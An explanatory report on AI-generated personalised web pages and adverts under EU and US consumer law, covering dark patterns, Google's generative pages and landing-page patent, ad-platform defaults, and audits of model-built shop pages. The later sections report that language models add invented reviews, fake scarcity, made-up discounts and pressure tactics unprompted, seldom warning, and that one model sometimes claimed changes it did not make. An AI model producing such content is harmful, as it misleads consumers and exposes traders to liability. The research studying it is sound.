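# AI-generated web pages and personalised marketing, and what they mean for consumer protection

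## Commercial web pages, adverts and the basic tests of consumer law

AI-generated marketing is advertising, web text or page design made by a generative model, a program that has learnt from large collections of text, images and code and produces new material on request. Personalised marketing changes the content, design or price a person sees according to data about them. Shops have done this for decades by inserting a name or a recommended product into a fixed template, but a generative model can write a whole new page for each visitor. Consumer protection law, which forbids businesses from misleading or pressuring people into buying, applies to these pages as it does to printed leaflets. However, its central tests date from 1980, 1983 and 2005, when most of a shop's customers saw much the same thing.

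### From advert to checkout

An online purchase often starts with an advert beside search results or in a social media feed. An advertising platform, a company that sells and places adverts, has chosen it for the person who sees it. Clicking the advert leads to a landing page, where the trader (a business that sells or promotes to consumers, or anyone acting for it) describes the product and invites the visitor to buy. The buyer then goes through the basket and the checkout, which has delivery options and a payment form, and may later use an account page to return the goods or cancel a subscription. McSpedden-Brown (2022) points out in *Dark commercial patterns*, a background report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that manipulative design can enter at any of these stages.

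The conversion rate is the share of visitors who do what the trader wants, such as buy or subscribe. It matters because traders pay for adverts whether or not anybody buys. Suppose a trader pays €0.50 for each click. If 2% of the people who click buy something, each sale costs €25 in advertising. If the rate rises to 2.5%, each sale costs €20.

Traders use A/B tests to look for small gains, such as an extra half percentage point in the share of visitors who buy. Software randomly shows each visitor version A or version B of a page, which may differ only in a button's colour or a headline's wording, and counts the purchases. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so a large enough gap in purchases can be attributed to the page. Suppose 10,000 people see each version, and 200 buy from A and 250 from B. The standard error of the difference, roughly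 how much it varies by chance, is √(0.020 × 0.980/10,000 + 0.025 × 0.975/10,000), or about 0.21 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.5 points is 2.4 times as large. If the two pages were equally effective, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance in fewer than two tests in a hundred. The trader keeps B and tests another change.

Sales figures don't show whether buyers liked the offer or misread the price. In 2015, an American ticket reseller found in an experiment that customers spent over 20% more when it didn't show compulsory fees until the end of the purchase. According to McSpedden-Brown, it then went back to hiding the fees to stay competitive.

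Four parties may shape a generated page or advert. The trader supplies the product and usually the request. The advertising platform may write or alter the advert as well as place it. A website builder, a tool that turns a description in ordinary language into a working site, adds its own templates and instructions. The developer of the model behind any of these may also shape the text, because its training choices affect what the model writes when nobody has specified the details. If a baker asks a website builder for "a page that sells" and the page includes the words "selling fast", the phrase could have come from the builder's instructions or from the model's training, and the baker may not know which. In an older version of this arrangement, some makers of plug-ins, small add-on programs for web shops, supply ready-made scarcity notices and messages about other shoppers' purchases. Identifying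 who wrote the words does not settle who is legally responsible for them.

### Dark patterns, persuasion and bad design

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull, a user interface designer, coined the term in 2010, and some writers now prefer "deceptive design". According to McSpedden-Brown, the OECD's consumer policy committee has a wider working definition, which covers business practices that use the arrangement of options on a screen to "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice".

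One everyday example is a countdown clock that shows ten minutes left on a discount and restarts at zero, so shoppers hurry for no reason. A subscriber who joined with one click finds the cancellation button in pale grey at the foot of a fourth screen, and many people give up before reaching it. An airline's checkout page opens with travel insurance already ticked. People tend to leave defaults alone, so a passenger in a rush pays for insurance without having chosen it.

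Ordinary persuasion also aims to change what people do. A coffee shop may praise its coffee, photograph it in good light and cut the price by 10%. The test in the preamble to the EU's main directive on selling to consumers is whether the influence impairs the buyer's ability to make an informed decision. A sale that really ends on Sunday gives people a true reason to hurry.

The *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, research for the European Commission, describes a blurred area between legitimate persuasion and illegitimate manipulation. Its mystery shoppers found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. That figure includes forced registration and nagging (repeated requests to change one's mind), so it measures how common pushy design is rather than how often traders break the law. A law against deception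 alone would miss both nagging and "confirmshaming" (labelling the button for refusing with text such as "No thanks, I prefer to pay more"), because neither has to deceive anyone.

Dark patterns are even harder to distinguish from merely bad design. A clumsy site hinders buying about as often as it hinders leaving, whereas a dark pattern favours the trader, so whom the design favours is a better clue than the designer's motive. McSpedden-Brown reports that designers often mean no harm and may not know that their pages contain dark patterns. A team that tests several cancellation pages and keeps the one with the fewest cancellations can end up making it difficult to cancel without having planned to. Under EU law, a dark pattern can be unlawful even if it is unintentional, according to the law firm Wiggin's (2022) summary of official European Commission guidance.

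### The European Union's tests

The EU's general law on selling to consumers is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, which member states have written into their national laws. It remains in force for now, but in November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would apply directly in member states. The DFA would re-enact the UCPD's substance, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

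Most of the UCPD's tests depend on a "transactional decision", which is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a right under the contract. Deciding not to act also counts, so the law can apply when a subscriber abandons a cancellation. The tests also use a hypothetical average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Judges can decide how that person would typically react without a survey. Where a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the tests use the average member of that group instead. They do the same where a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

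A misleading action is a practice that contains false information, or whose overall presentation deceives even though every fact in it is correct. The deception must concern a listed matter, such as the product's main characteristics, availability or price, and must be likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

A misleading omission leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, wording it unclearly or giving it too late also counts, as does failing to make clear that a message is commercial. Judges allow for the limits of the medium, since a small advert has less room than a web page.

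A commercial practice is aggressive if, through harassment, coercion or undue influence, it significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer. A court considers, among other things, the timing and persistence of the practice, whether the trader knowingly exploited a grave misfortune, and whether the trader put disproportionate barriers, such as a buried cancellation button, in the way of someone ending a contract.

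A general ban backs up these tests by prohibiting practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. A blacklist, which is checked first, covers practices that are unfair in all circumstances, with no need to consider the average consumer. The restarting countdown is on the blacklist because point 7 forbids falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to force an immediate decision.

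### The American tests

The basic American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which declares unlawful "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (U.S. Code, 2018). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has explained "unfair" and "deceptive" in separate policy statements.

Deception has three elements, which the FTC (1983) drew from decided cases. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the group the seller has targeted. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do about the product. The FTC does not have to prove that any customer was deceived or that the seller intended to deceive, though proof that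 a seller meant to imply a claim lets the FTC presume that the claim was material.

The FTC judges an advert by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, so sellers are not responsible for every misunderstanding. In a 1963 decision, it said that a few misguided people might think all Danish pastry came from Denmark, but that a seller need not answer for their mistake. Obvious exaggeration, known as puffery, is usually allowed too. However, the FTC considers an advert's overall impression, and small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

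A practice can be unfair without involving any falsehood. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC required an injury to consumers that is substantial, that they could not reasonably have avoided, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The statute now binds the agency to these conditions, in a subsection that *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes. In one older case, servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the householder agreed to buy. Emotional harm does not ordinarily count as a substantial injury, but a small loss to a large number of people can, which matters for anything on a busy website.

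### "Only 2 left"

A shop that displays "only 2 left" on its page for a kettle while it has 400 in its warehouse commits a misleading action under the UCPD. The statement is false, it concerns availability, and it is likely to make an average consumer buy at once instead of comparing prices or waiting. If the trader insists that the message is true, a court can demand evidence and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader provides none.

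The other European routes are less certain. A line of text on a page hardly amounts to harassment or coercion, so the test for aggressive practices is of little help. Point 7 of the blacklist covers claims about limited time, whereas this message is about limited stock. Point 18 covers false information about the possibility of finding a product, but only where the trader intends to sell on terms worse than the market's. *Dark patterns*, by the Finnish consumer authority (KKV), takes a firm line and lists "only one left" notices alongside fake timers as examples of pressure. The DFA would remove the doubt because its proposed ban names false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

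In the United States, the message is deceptive. It is an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The shop cannot defend it as puffery, because a reasonable person would take a precise number literally. According to JD Supra's *The FTC Blacklists Dark Patterns*, a 2022 FTC staff report used an almost identical message, "Only two left in stock", as an example of false scarcity. Unfairness would be harder to prove. Two of the conditions are easy to meet, because visitors cannot check the stock themselves and a false message benefits only the seller. But the FTC would also have to show substantial injury, and a customer who wanted a kettle and paid the usual price has not lost much.

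If a shop really has two kettles left and no more are coming, "only 2 left" is useful information. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts that low-stock claims can be legitimate, as the law firm CMS's *Dark patterns remain firmly under the regulator's spotlight* records. But if new stock will arrive shortly, the message is probably misleading, because the buyer has no need to hurry. The CMA's *Urgency claims and price reduction claims* includes this example, along with a shop that automatically displays a message that 20 people are viewing a product when 20 people have viewed it in the past hour. It advises that the data behind an automatic claim should match the wording precisely. The lawfulness of "only 2 left" therefore depends on a stock figure that does not appear on the page, and a model that writes the phrase without access to that figure has no basis for it.

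### What generation adds

The most obvious change is cost. A shop used to have a modest number of versions of a page, because a copywriter or designer had to spend time on each one, and an A/B test compared two. A model can produce another version at very little cost, so a trader can have one for every product, search phrase or visitor. A false claim that the model tends to produce can then appear on thousands of pages at once.

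The pages can also differ between visitors. Both legal systems adjust their hypothetical consumer to the group a trader targets, but neither the 2005 directive nor the FTC's 1983 statement describes a group with only one member. Inspection is also harder, because an inspector who opens the page sees the version generated for them, which may differ from what a consumer saw.

The customer may be the first person to read an AI-generated web page, so there may be no copywriter who could have checked the stock before a claim such as "only 2 left" appeared. McSpedden-Brown described an early form of this problem in automated testing, where an algorithm adjusts the interface towards a sales target and may produce a dark pattern that no human designer chose. EU law still does not excuse the trader, because a court can order an unfair practice to stop without proof of intention or negligence.

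## How AI systems build a page or an advert for one customer

People use "AI-generated" for software that does quite different jobs, and the job determines how much of a page goes live without anyone at the shop reading it. An imaginary shop, for example, sells one mattress for €400.

### Choosing, filling in and generating

In the simplest arrangement, a shop's copywriter writes four headlines, and software shows each visitor the one they seem most likely to respond to. The choice may depend on a lot of personal data, but a person wrote every version and could have checked it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers a similar option. Its *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* describes an optional feature that shows text the advertiser has supplied as the headline, main text or description, wherever that is likely to improve results.

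Filling a template gives the software more freedom. A designer fixes the layout, with slots for a headline and a short description, and a model writes the words to fill them. The text can therefore include new claims that nobody at the shop wrote. The price, the payment button and the link to the returns policy stay where the designer put them.

A generative interface is a page or screen for which a model writes the layout, text and controls on request, instead of filling in a fixed template. The model determines which information comes first, what the buttons say and whether a box starts ticked. It can create a pre-ticked insurance box or a pale cancellation button only where it controls the layout.

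Commercial tools often mix these methods. Another Meta feature generates several backgrounds for a product photo and delivers the version the audience is most likely to respond to.

### From a click to a page

Two people click on the mattress shop's adverts, and the shop generates a whole page for each. Marta is on her phone at 11.40 p.m. and has searched for "mattress for bad back". Tom is on a laptop at lunchtime and has searched for "cheap double mattress delivered this week". The search phrase, device, time, rough location and any earlier visits are all signals about the visitor.

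The software then fetches the product record, which lists a medium-firm foam mattress at €400, with 58 in stock and delivery in three days. Buyers can return the mattress within 100 nights for a €40 collection fee. Without this record, the model would have to guess these details, as in the "only 2 left" example.

Next, the software combines the signals and the record with the shop's standing instruction to the model. Such instructions can be long. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) published one of about 3,000 words from an early prototype of Google's page generator. It contains a general philosophy ("build interactive apps first"), worked examples, planning steps, many technical rules, and spaces for the date and the user's location. It requires the model to check facts by searching the web and forbids dummy controls. The researchers also found that rewriting a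 short passage about style could change the colours and fonts of the whole page, including its generated images. A shop could use such a passage to keep its usual look.

The model outputs the page as code, which other programs then correct automatically. The Google researchers list nine small programs that ran on each page in the prototype. Some repaired faulty code, one reported errors from the user's browser, and another dealt with icons the model had made up. None of the nine compares the page's claims with a source, so accuracy depends on whether the model followed the instruction to search. A shop could write a program that compares every price and delivery date with the product record. Checking "ideal for a bad back" would be harder, because the record has no information about back problems.

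Then the browser displays the page. Google's system often took a minute or two to generate a page, though users waited about half as long if they could start on a partly finished one. Few shoppers would wait that long, so at that speed a shop would have to prepare pages in advance for likely kinds of visitor. A generated headline takes far less time because it is only a few words.

Marta's page opens with "Medium-firm support, and 100 nights to make up your mind". Below this, it shows a drawing of the foam layers, reviews from buyers who mention their backs, and a button marked "Start my 100 nights". Tom's page opens with "€400, at your door in three days", followed by a size chart and a button marked "Buy now". He has to scroll down to learn about the trial. Both pages list the €40 collection charge in the last line.

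Both visitors see the same price, and every statement on both pages is true. But the charge matters more to Marta, because her page mainly offers the trial and pressing her button commits her to paying €400. A manager who checked only Tom's page would probably see nothing wrong with where that last line appears.

Finally, the software measures the response, including how far each visitor scrolled and whether they bought. A page made for Marta alone yields one sale or none, which is too little data for a comparison like the earlier A/B test, which needed 10,000 visitors for each version. So the software has to pool results from pages that share a feature, for instance by comparing all the pages that open with the trial with all those that open with the price. The shop can use the results to revise its instruction or to train the model on sales, which has its own risks.

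### How generated pages compare with human work

Leviathan and colleagues tested whether people like such pages. To compare them with good human work, they hired freelance web developers to build pages for the same prompts, and released these pages as a dataset called PAGEN. Of the 34 developers they approached, 18 accepted. They paid $100 to $130 for each page, which took three to five hours on average. The developers could use AI tools, so "human expert" here means a professional working in the usual way.

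The main test used 100 prompts sampled from LMArena, a site where people put questions to chatbots, minus eight that the researchers removed as nonsensical or sensitive. Two raters saw each pair of results side by side and either chose one or stayed neutral. They preferred the expert's page in 50.0% of comparisons and the generated page in 35.3%, and were neutral in about 15%. They preferred the generated page to the model's ordinary formatted text, with headings and lists, in 82.8% of comparisons, to plain text in 97.0%, and to the top website in Google's search results in 90%. On a second set of 100 prompts, all requests for information, they preferred the expert's page by a wider margin, 55.5% to 30.0%.

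A trader may well accept a slightly worse page if it takes a minute or two of computing instead of half a day's work, particularly if the alternative is one page for everybody. The experts' lead may also have shrunk. In the same paper, an older and smaller Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, made errors in 60% of its outputs, while Gemini 3 made none.

The test is weaker evidence about shops. The raters saw finished pages, so slow generation didn't count against the system. Few of the information prompts were about shopping (one asked for the best air fryers), and the raters said which page they preferred but didn't spend any money.

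In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had 14 models generate screens, including landing pages and shop listings, from 500 instructions. A panel of simulated users scored the screenshots, and their overall scores closely followed human ratings (a correlation of 0.92). The best model scored 4.83 out of 5 for how easy its screens were to understand but 2.82 for transparency, which was the lowest of the five scores for every model. A generated page can evidently look clear without being open about what lies behind it. However, screenshots don't show whether a cancellation button works, and simulated users only stand in for real customers.

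### How much people's tastes differ

All this treats quality as something most people would agree on. Peng, Bigham and Wu tested that assumption in April 2026 in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. They generated four versions of each of 100 phone screens, giving six pairs per screen and 600 in all, and asked 20 people to judge every pair.

On average, two participants picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which here is about 1 − 0.376/0.5, or 0.25. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

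So there is no single best design for a trader to find. In the study, roughly 30% of judgments went against the majority's choice, and a page that wins an A/B test could still be wrong for a large minority of customers. This is a reasonable argument for personalising a page's appearance. Agreement reached 72% for forms but only 54% to 57% for login, camera and media player screens, so a trader has relatively little reason, on grounds of taste, to redesign an order form for each customer.

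At least some of the disagreement reflects consistent personal taste rather than random choice. The researchers asked participants to explain their choices on the most divisive pairs, and 13 of the 20 did. People who favoured readability over visual polish in their explanations for one half of the prompts tended to do the same for the other half (a correlation of 0.92). Preferences for light or dark colours were less consistent (0.53).

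The researchers then tried to learn a new user's taste from eight choices, which take two or three minutes. Their method first gives every earlier participant equal weight. After each choice, it multiplies each participant's weight by the probability that they would have made the same choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The earlier participants who most resemble the new user therefore end up with the most weight. To predict which of two unseen screens the user will prefer, the method looks up similar pairs and combines the earlier participants' preferences according to those weights.

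Twelve new users then compared screens from four systems. Screens picked by this method won 60.35% of their comparisons. When another AI model picked from the same candidates using the user's own written description of their tastes, its choices won 50.9%. People who had said they wanted minimal screens sometimes picked denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

The sample was small and unusual, with twelve people aged 25 to 32, all from one institution's mailing list. The eight choices also contributed less than the headline result suggests. In the earlier tests, the method predicted 61.12% of choices without any information about the user and 62.05% with it, so most of its accuracy came from tastes that people share. Nobody bought anything, so the study shows that people like different screens, but not that a shop could use those differences to sell more.

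### Google's patent on replacement landing pages

On 27 January 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office granted Google patent US12536233B1, "AI-generated content page tailored to a specific user". It describes a system in which Google would write an organisation's landing page itself. According to PPC Land, a trade news site about online advertising, the system first assembles an ordinary page of search results when someone with a user account types in a query. It then calculates a "landing page score" for the top unpaid result from a particular organisation. If the score is above a threshold, the results the searcher sees also include a link to an AI-generated version of that organisation's page.

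Confusingly, a high score means the page needs replacing. The score can depend on the page's conversion rate, its bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave without going further), its click-through rate (the share of people who click a link after seeing it) or the quality of its design or content. In one version, the lack of a product filter counts as poor performance.

The model that writes the replacement uses the current query, earlier queries and other information from the person's account. In the patent's example, someone searches for laptops for architecture, then for 3D modelling, then for a particular brand, and gets a page that reflects all three searches. The page can include a personalised headline, suggested filters, a list of products, a chatbot and a button linking to a product page.

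The system described in the patent can produce new parts of a page in response to users' reactions to the ones it has already generated. According to Practical Ecommerce's *Google Patent Signals New Search Layer*, clicks, time on the page and purchases also refine later versions. The conversion rate could therefore affect both whether the system replaces a page and how it improves the replacement. If the mattress shop made its €40 charge clearer by moving it to the top of the page, and sold fewer mattresses as a result, the page could become a candidate for replacement. Marta might then buy from a page that the shop had never seen, which raises the question of who is responsible for it.

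Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Generated Landing Page Patent Is Limited To Shopping & Ads* argues that the patent covers only shopping and advertising, because all its examples and measures concern online shops, product listings or paid adverts, and none concerns news or blogs. Some commentators had feared that Google would replace any website it judged to be weak. The link to the generated page can itself be part of an advert. A patent gives legal rights over an invention whether or not it becomes a product, and Practical Ecommerce points out that Google may never introduce these pages.

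### What traders and platforms use in late 2026

Website builders and shop platforms mostly use AI to generate content while a trader is setting up. Wix's builder can draft a whole site from a conversation with the owner, and Shopify's tools can draft a product description from a few details. The trader can read the draft before publishing it, and every visitor normally gets the same page. Much of the tailoring to individuals happens before the visit, in the adverts that bring people to the page.

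For search adverts, Google's main tool is AI Max, a set of features that an advertiser can add to a campaign. One of them, text customization, fills the advert's template with headlines and descriptions generated to suit the search. Another, final URL expansion, sends the visitor to whichever existing page on the advertiser's site Google predicts will perform best.

According to PPC Land's coverage of AI Max, text customization copies phrases from the landing page and generates new ones based on it. It refreshes them at least every 48 hours, so an advert could promote an offer for up to two days after the shop had removed it. Google guarantees that the text will be relevant to what the advertiser sells, and says it won't write about make-up if the landing page covers only shampoo, but a relevant headline can still be false. Advertisers can add rules in ordinary language. *We’re expanding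 beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally* (Grover, 2026) gives the example "don't imply our products are cheap".

Hundreds of thousands of advertisers use AI Max, according to *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026). Whether it increases sales is disputed. In Google's internal figures, which exclude retailers, advertisers average 7% more conversions or conversion value at a similar cost when they use all its features instead of search matching alone. PPC Land cites an outside analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns in which AI Max earned about 35% less revenue per unit of advertising spending than older ways of matching adverts to searches. Advertisers have another reason to adopt it, because some of Google's newest advert formats require either AI Max or Performance Max (a more automated type of campaign) with text customization.

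Google announced several of these formats in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). When someone searches for an espresso machine, Google's Gemini model would write them an explanation of why a particular product may suit them. In a related format that Google was testing in May, Google calls the explanation "independent", although it appears inside an advert labelled "Sponsored". Gemini can also put together a deal for a particular search, such as a bundle of products, using items and limits that the trader has supplied.

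Whole generated interfaces have reached the public too. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) announced in *Generative UI* that in November 2025 Google began adding them to its Gemini app and to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. These pages answer users' questions and are not landing pages for traders.

Meta's equivalent is Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an aim, a budget, a country, and pictures and text, and the system determines who sees which version, where and at what price. Meta can also generate new wording from the advertiser's original text, previous adverts or business page. In June 2026 the company announced tools that need only context and guidance from the advertiser (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*).

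Default settings matter because busy advertisers tend to leave them unchanged, as airline passengers do with pre-ticked insurance. The sources for the defaults below are Google, Ervin, PPC Land, Meta's guide and Vettasseri (2025), in *Marketing API*. The Meta defaults apply to adverts that an advertiser's own software creates through Meta's programming interface.

| Setting | What it does | Starting position |
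|---|---|---|
| Google text customization | Writes headlines and descriptions | On when the advertiser turns on AI Max; also on after the automatic upgrade, from September 2026, of campaigns that already used generated text |
| Google final URL expansion | Picks the landing page from the trader's site | On when the advertiser turns on AI Max; off after that automatic upgrade |
| Meta dynamic media | Adds videos from the trader's catalogue to its catalogue adverts | On since September 2025 |
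| Meta image fitting | Adapts pictures to the place where the advert appears | On |
| Meta generated backgrounds | Creates new backgrounds for product photos | Off until the advertiser opts in |

Advertisers can switch all of these off, but only if they know about them. Hayley Owen of the advertising agency Deutsch told Marketing Brew (2026) that her team has to "play Whac-A-Mole" to find features that platforms have turned on without telling the team. Meta replied that since March 2026 it has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of its automatic creative features, whereas previously a new campaign could return to the default. Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* recommends leaving the text and landing-page settings on.

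The platforms also differ in when they ask a person to review the result. Advertisers who use AI-generated features through Meta's programming interface must keep the advert paused until they have previewed it. This rule has a gap for Meta's tool that translates the speech in a video advert from English into Spanish, because the preview contains only the first six seconds. Meta generates the rest after publication, and the advertiser cannot edit it. In *About text customization in Search campaigns*, Google advises advertisers to monitor the generated text for accuracy in a campaign report, by which time customers may already have read it.

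## Dark patterns that models add without being asked

A baker who asks a website builder for "a page that sells" may get a countdown clock, a made-up review or a pre-ticked box without asking for any of them. Two groups of researchers have measured how often language models add such features. In both cases people labelled the generated pages, so the results depend partly on what those people counted as dark patterns.

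### Five strategies

Both groups used a vocabulary from *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024). The paper merges ten earlier lists, half of them from regulators, and reduces their 262 entries to 64, since many described the same trick under different names. The vocabulary has three levels: a general strategy, an angle of attack, and the concrete form on the screen. A countdown timer, for example, is a form of urgency, which belongs to the strategy called social engineering. The definition of a dark pattern does not depend on the designer's intent, so it also applies to a page that no designer made.

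The examples of the five strategies below come from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), for which Mathur, Acar and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping websites. The shops may have changed since.

Interface interference makes some choices on the screen stand out more than others. Greenfingers, a garden shop, greyed out the option to refuse, so it looked disabled although it worked. Forced action makes people do something extra to get what they came for, as when The RealReal required visitors to open an account before they could look at its products. Social engineering exploits common habits of mind, such as hurrying when time seems short. JustFab, a fashion shop, showed an hour-long countdown for an offer that was still valid afterwards.

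Sneaking hides or delays information that people would want. Ava's Flowers, for example, added an unrequested $3.99 greeting card to a customer's basket. Obstruction makes a task harder than necessary. Savage X, for instance, let customers join its $49.95 membership online but made them phone to cancel.

These dark patterns are all features of a page. Chatbots can also manipulate people through conversation, which *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) treats as a separate kind of dark pattern.

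### The shoe-shop experiment

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, recruited people online who knew some programming and asked them to build web pages for an imaginary company that sells well-known trainers and its own shoe, "The Schu". The participants used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. Ten built a product catalogue, and ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT for two revisions, to sell more of The Schu or to bring in more subscribers.

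The researchers wanted the design decisions to come from the model, so they kept only conversations with neutral prompts. A neutral prompt could not mention a design object such as a button, a design operation such as "emphasize", or a word such as "force". "We need to get more people to buy our product" was acceptable. They discarded 30 of the 50 submissions, some for breaking this rule and others because they were incomplete or didn't follow the instructions.

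Of the 20 first versions, 14 had no dark patterns. By the third version, every page had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The catalogues averaged six and the newsletter pages three. One catalogue started with a banner that moved up and down to attract attention. Two revisions later, it also had invented reviews, low-stock notices, a limited-time offer and a comparison table that listed an exact price for The Schu but only a price range for its rivals.

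The average of five is a generous count because it includes four types of pattern that Krauß and colleagues added to Gray and colleagues' list and concede are arguable. These are discounts, placing the favoured product first, made-up product comparisons, and sign-ups hidden in a longer process. They account for 30 of the 101 patterns in the final pages, and discounts alone for 18. A real discount is ordinary persuasion, but the model had made up all the prices, discounts and reviews on these pages, so a shop that published them unchanged would be advertising offers that didn't exist.

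ChatGPT rarely gave any warning. It explained what it was doing, and told one participant that it used "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". But it mentioned a possible problem in only one reply, where it advised that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". Three other conversations contained fainter hints, such as a suggestion to replace the review text with real customer feedback "if available", and the remaining 16 contained none.

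Most participants didn't see a problem either. Seventeen of the 20 were satisfied or very satisfied with their page. Nine judged its morality positively and six negatively, and only four of those six cited deception or pressure, such as fake reviews. Yet when asked who should be responsible for any bad consequences, 17 named the person who had written the prompts, meaning themselves, and two named the shop owner. The researchers acknowledge that people may take more care with a real shop.

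Krauß and colleagues then reran five of the conversations on two other models, choosing three that had produced many dark patterns and two that had produced few. ChatGPT's final pages had 30 patterns, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had 22, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash's had only five, with none on one page. The researchers describe the behaviour as similar across models, which fits Claude better than Gemini. Gemini did recommend pop-ups for visitors who were about to leave, but it sometimes described changes without making them, which kept its count low. Claude gave the only explicit warning about law and ethics, in one of its five conversations.

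### An audit of 1,080 shop components

It is hard to compare models or prompts with only 20 pages. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 312 components, which are single parts of a shop's website such as a search box or a sales banner, and found dark patterns in 37% of them. They presented a larger audit with newer models, *Deception at Scale*, in 2026.

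The larger audit covered DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 3 Beta and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model generated 15 types of component six times under each of three conditions. The instructions mentioned no goal, business goals (such as larger orders and returning visitors) or usability goals (such as efficiency and clearly visible functions). The coders found at least one dark pattern in 603 of the 1,080 components (55.8%) and two or more in 30.6%.

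DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. Only the differences between DeepSeek-V3 and the two models with the highest rates were statistically significant.

Differences between components were larger. Sales banners were the most likely to contain a dark pattern, followed by membership sign-ups, with membership cancellation and account creation tied for third. Search boxes and order tracking were the least likely. The earlier audit had a similar ranking, with dark patterns in 92% of newsletter sign-ups, 88% of discount offers, 75% of membership sign-ups and 67% of sales banners, but in few or no search boxes. Dark patterns are therefore most common where a shop can gain from the visitor's decision.

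The instructions also affected how often dark patterns appeared. With no stated goal, 52.5% of components had a dark pattern. Business goals raised the rate to 68.3%, and usability goals lowered it to 46.7%. The increase was far too large to attribute to chance, but the decrease was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The number of separate patterns rose even more steeply under business goals, from 294 to 504. Of the 210 extra patterns, 175 were interface interference and 31 were social engineering. So a trader who mentions sales will mostly get more prominent buttons and banners, along with some added pressure on customers.

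### Prompts meant to remove the patterns

Chen and colleagues next tested whether better instructions would help. They used the models with the highest and lowest rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and six types of component, two each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. They ran three new instructions six times for each model and component type, which produced 216 more components.

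One instruction told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. Another listed six things to avoid, such as hiding important information or making an interaction harder than necessary. The last gave twelve positive rules based on human values, such as protecting users' economic interests, ensuring informed consent and helping users feel calm and in control. Each model generated 36 components per instruction. The table compares the results with those for the same models and components in the main audit.

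| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro: components with a dark pattern | DeepSeek-V3: components with a dark pattern | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability goals | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive design | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| Six things not to do | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
| Twelve human values | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

The human-values instruction had the lowest rate, 15.3 points below the rate with no stated goal. But each row had only 72 components, and the gap is about 1.9 times its standard error. A test across all five rows gives p = 0.21, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count halved, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. A website builder would have to test the twelve rules on its own model before relying on them.

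The instructions also worked better on some strategies than on others. When the human-values rules replaced no stated goal, instances of interface interference fell from 43 to 26, and those of forced action from 15 to 6. Social engineering, which puts psychological pressure on the customer, stayed at 11 and was between 10 and 12 under every instruction. This group includes invented deadlines and shortages, which are among the patterns most likely to be illegal. An instruction to respect users does not give the model a sale's real end date or the number of items in stock.

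Usability goals may have failed because good usability and pushy selling can look alike. Chen and colleagues saw models respond to "high visibility" with vividly coloured sales banners. The human-values rules led to more specific changes, such as a "View Details" button in place of "Buy Now". Another remedy is to have software correct the page after the model writes it.

### How much of this would mislead a customer?

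Of the 671 instances of interface interference in the main audit, 226 were "colour psychology", the use of colour to influence how people feel or act. Excluding them would reduce the total number of dark patterns by about a fifth, from 1,061 to 835. The share of components with at least one dark pattern, 55.8%, would also fall, depending on how many had colour psychology as their only dark pattern.

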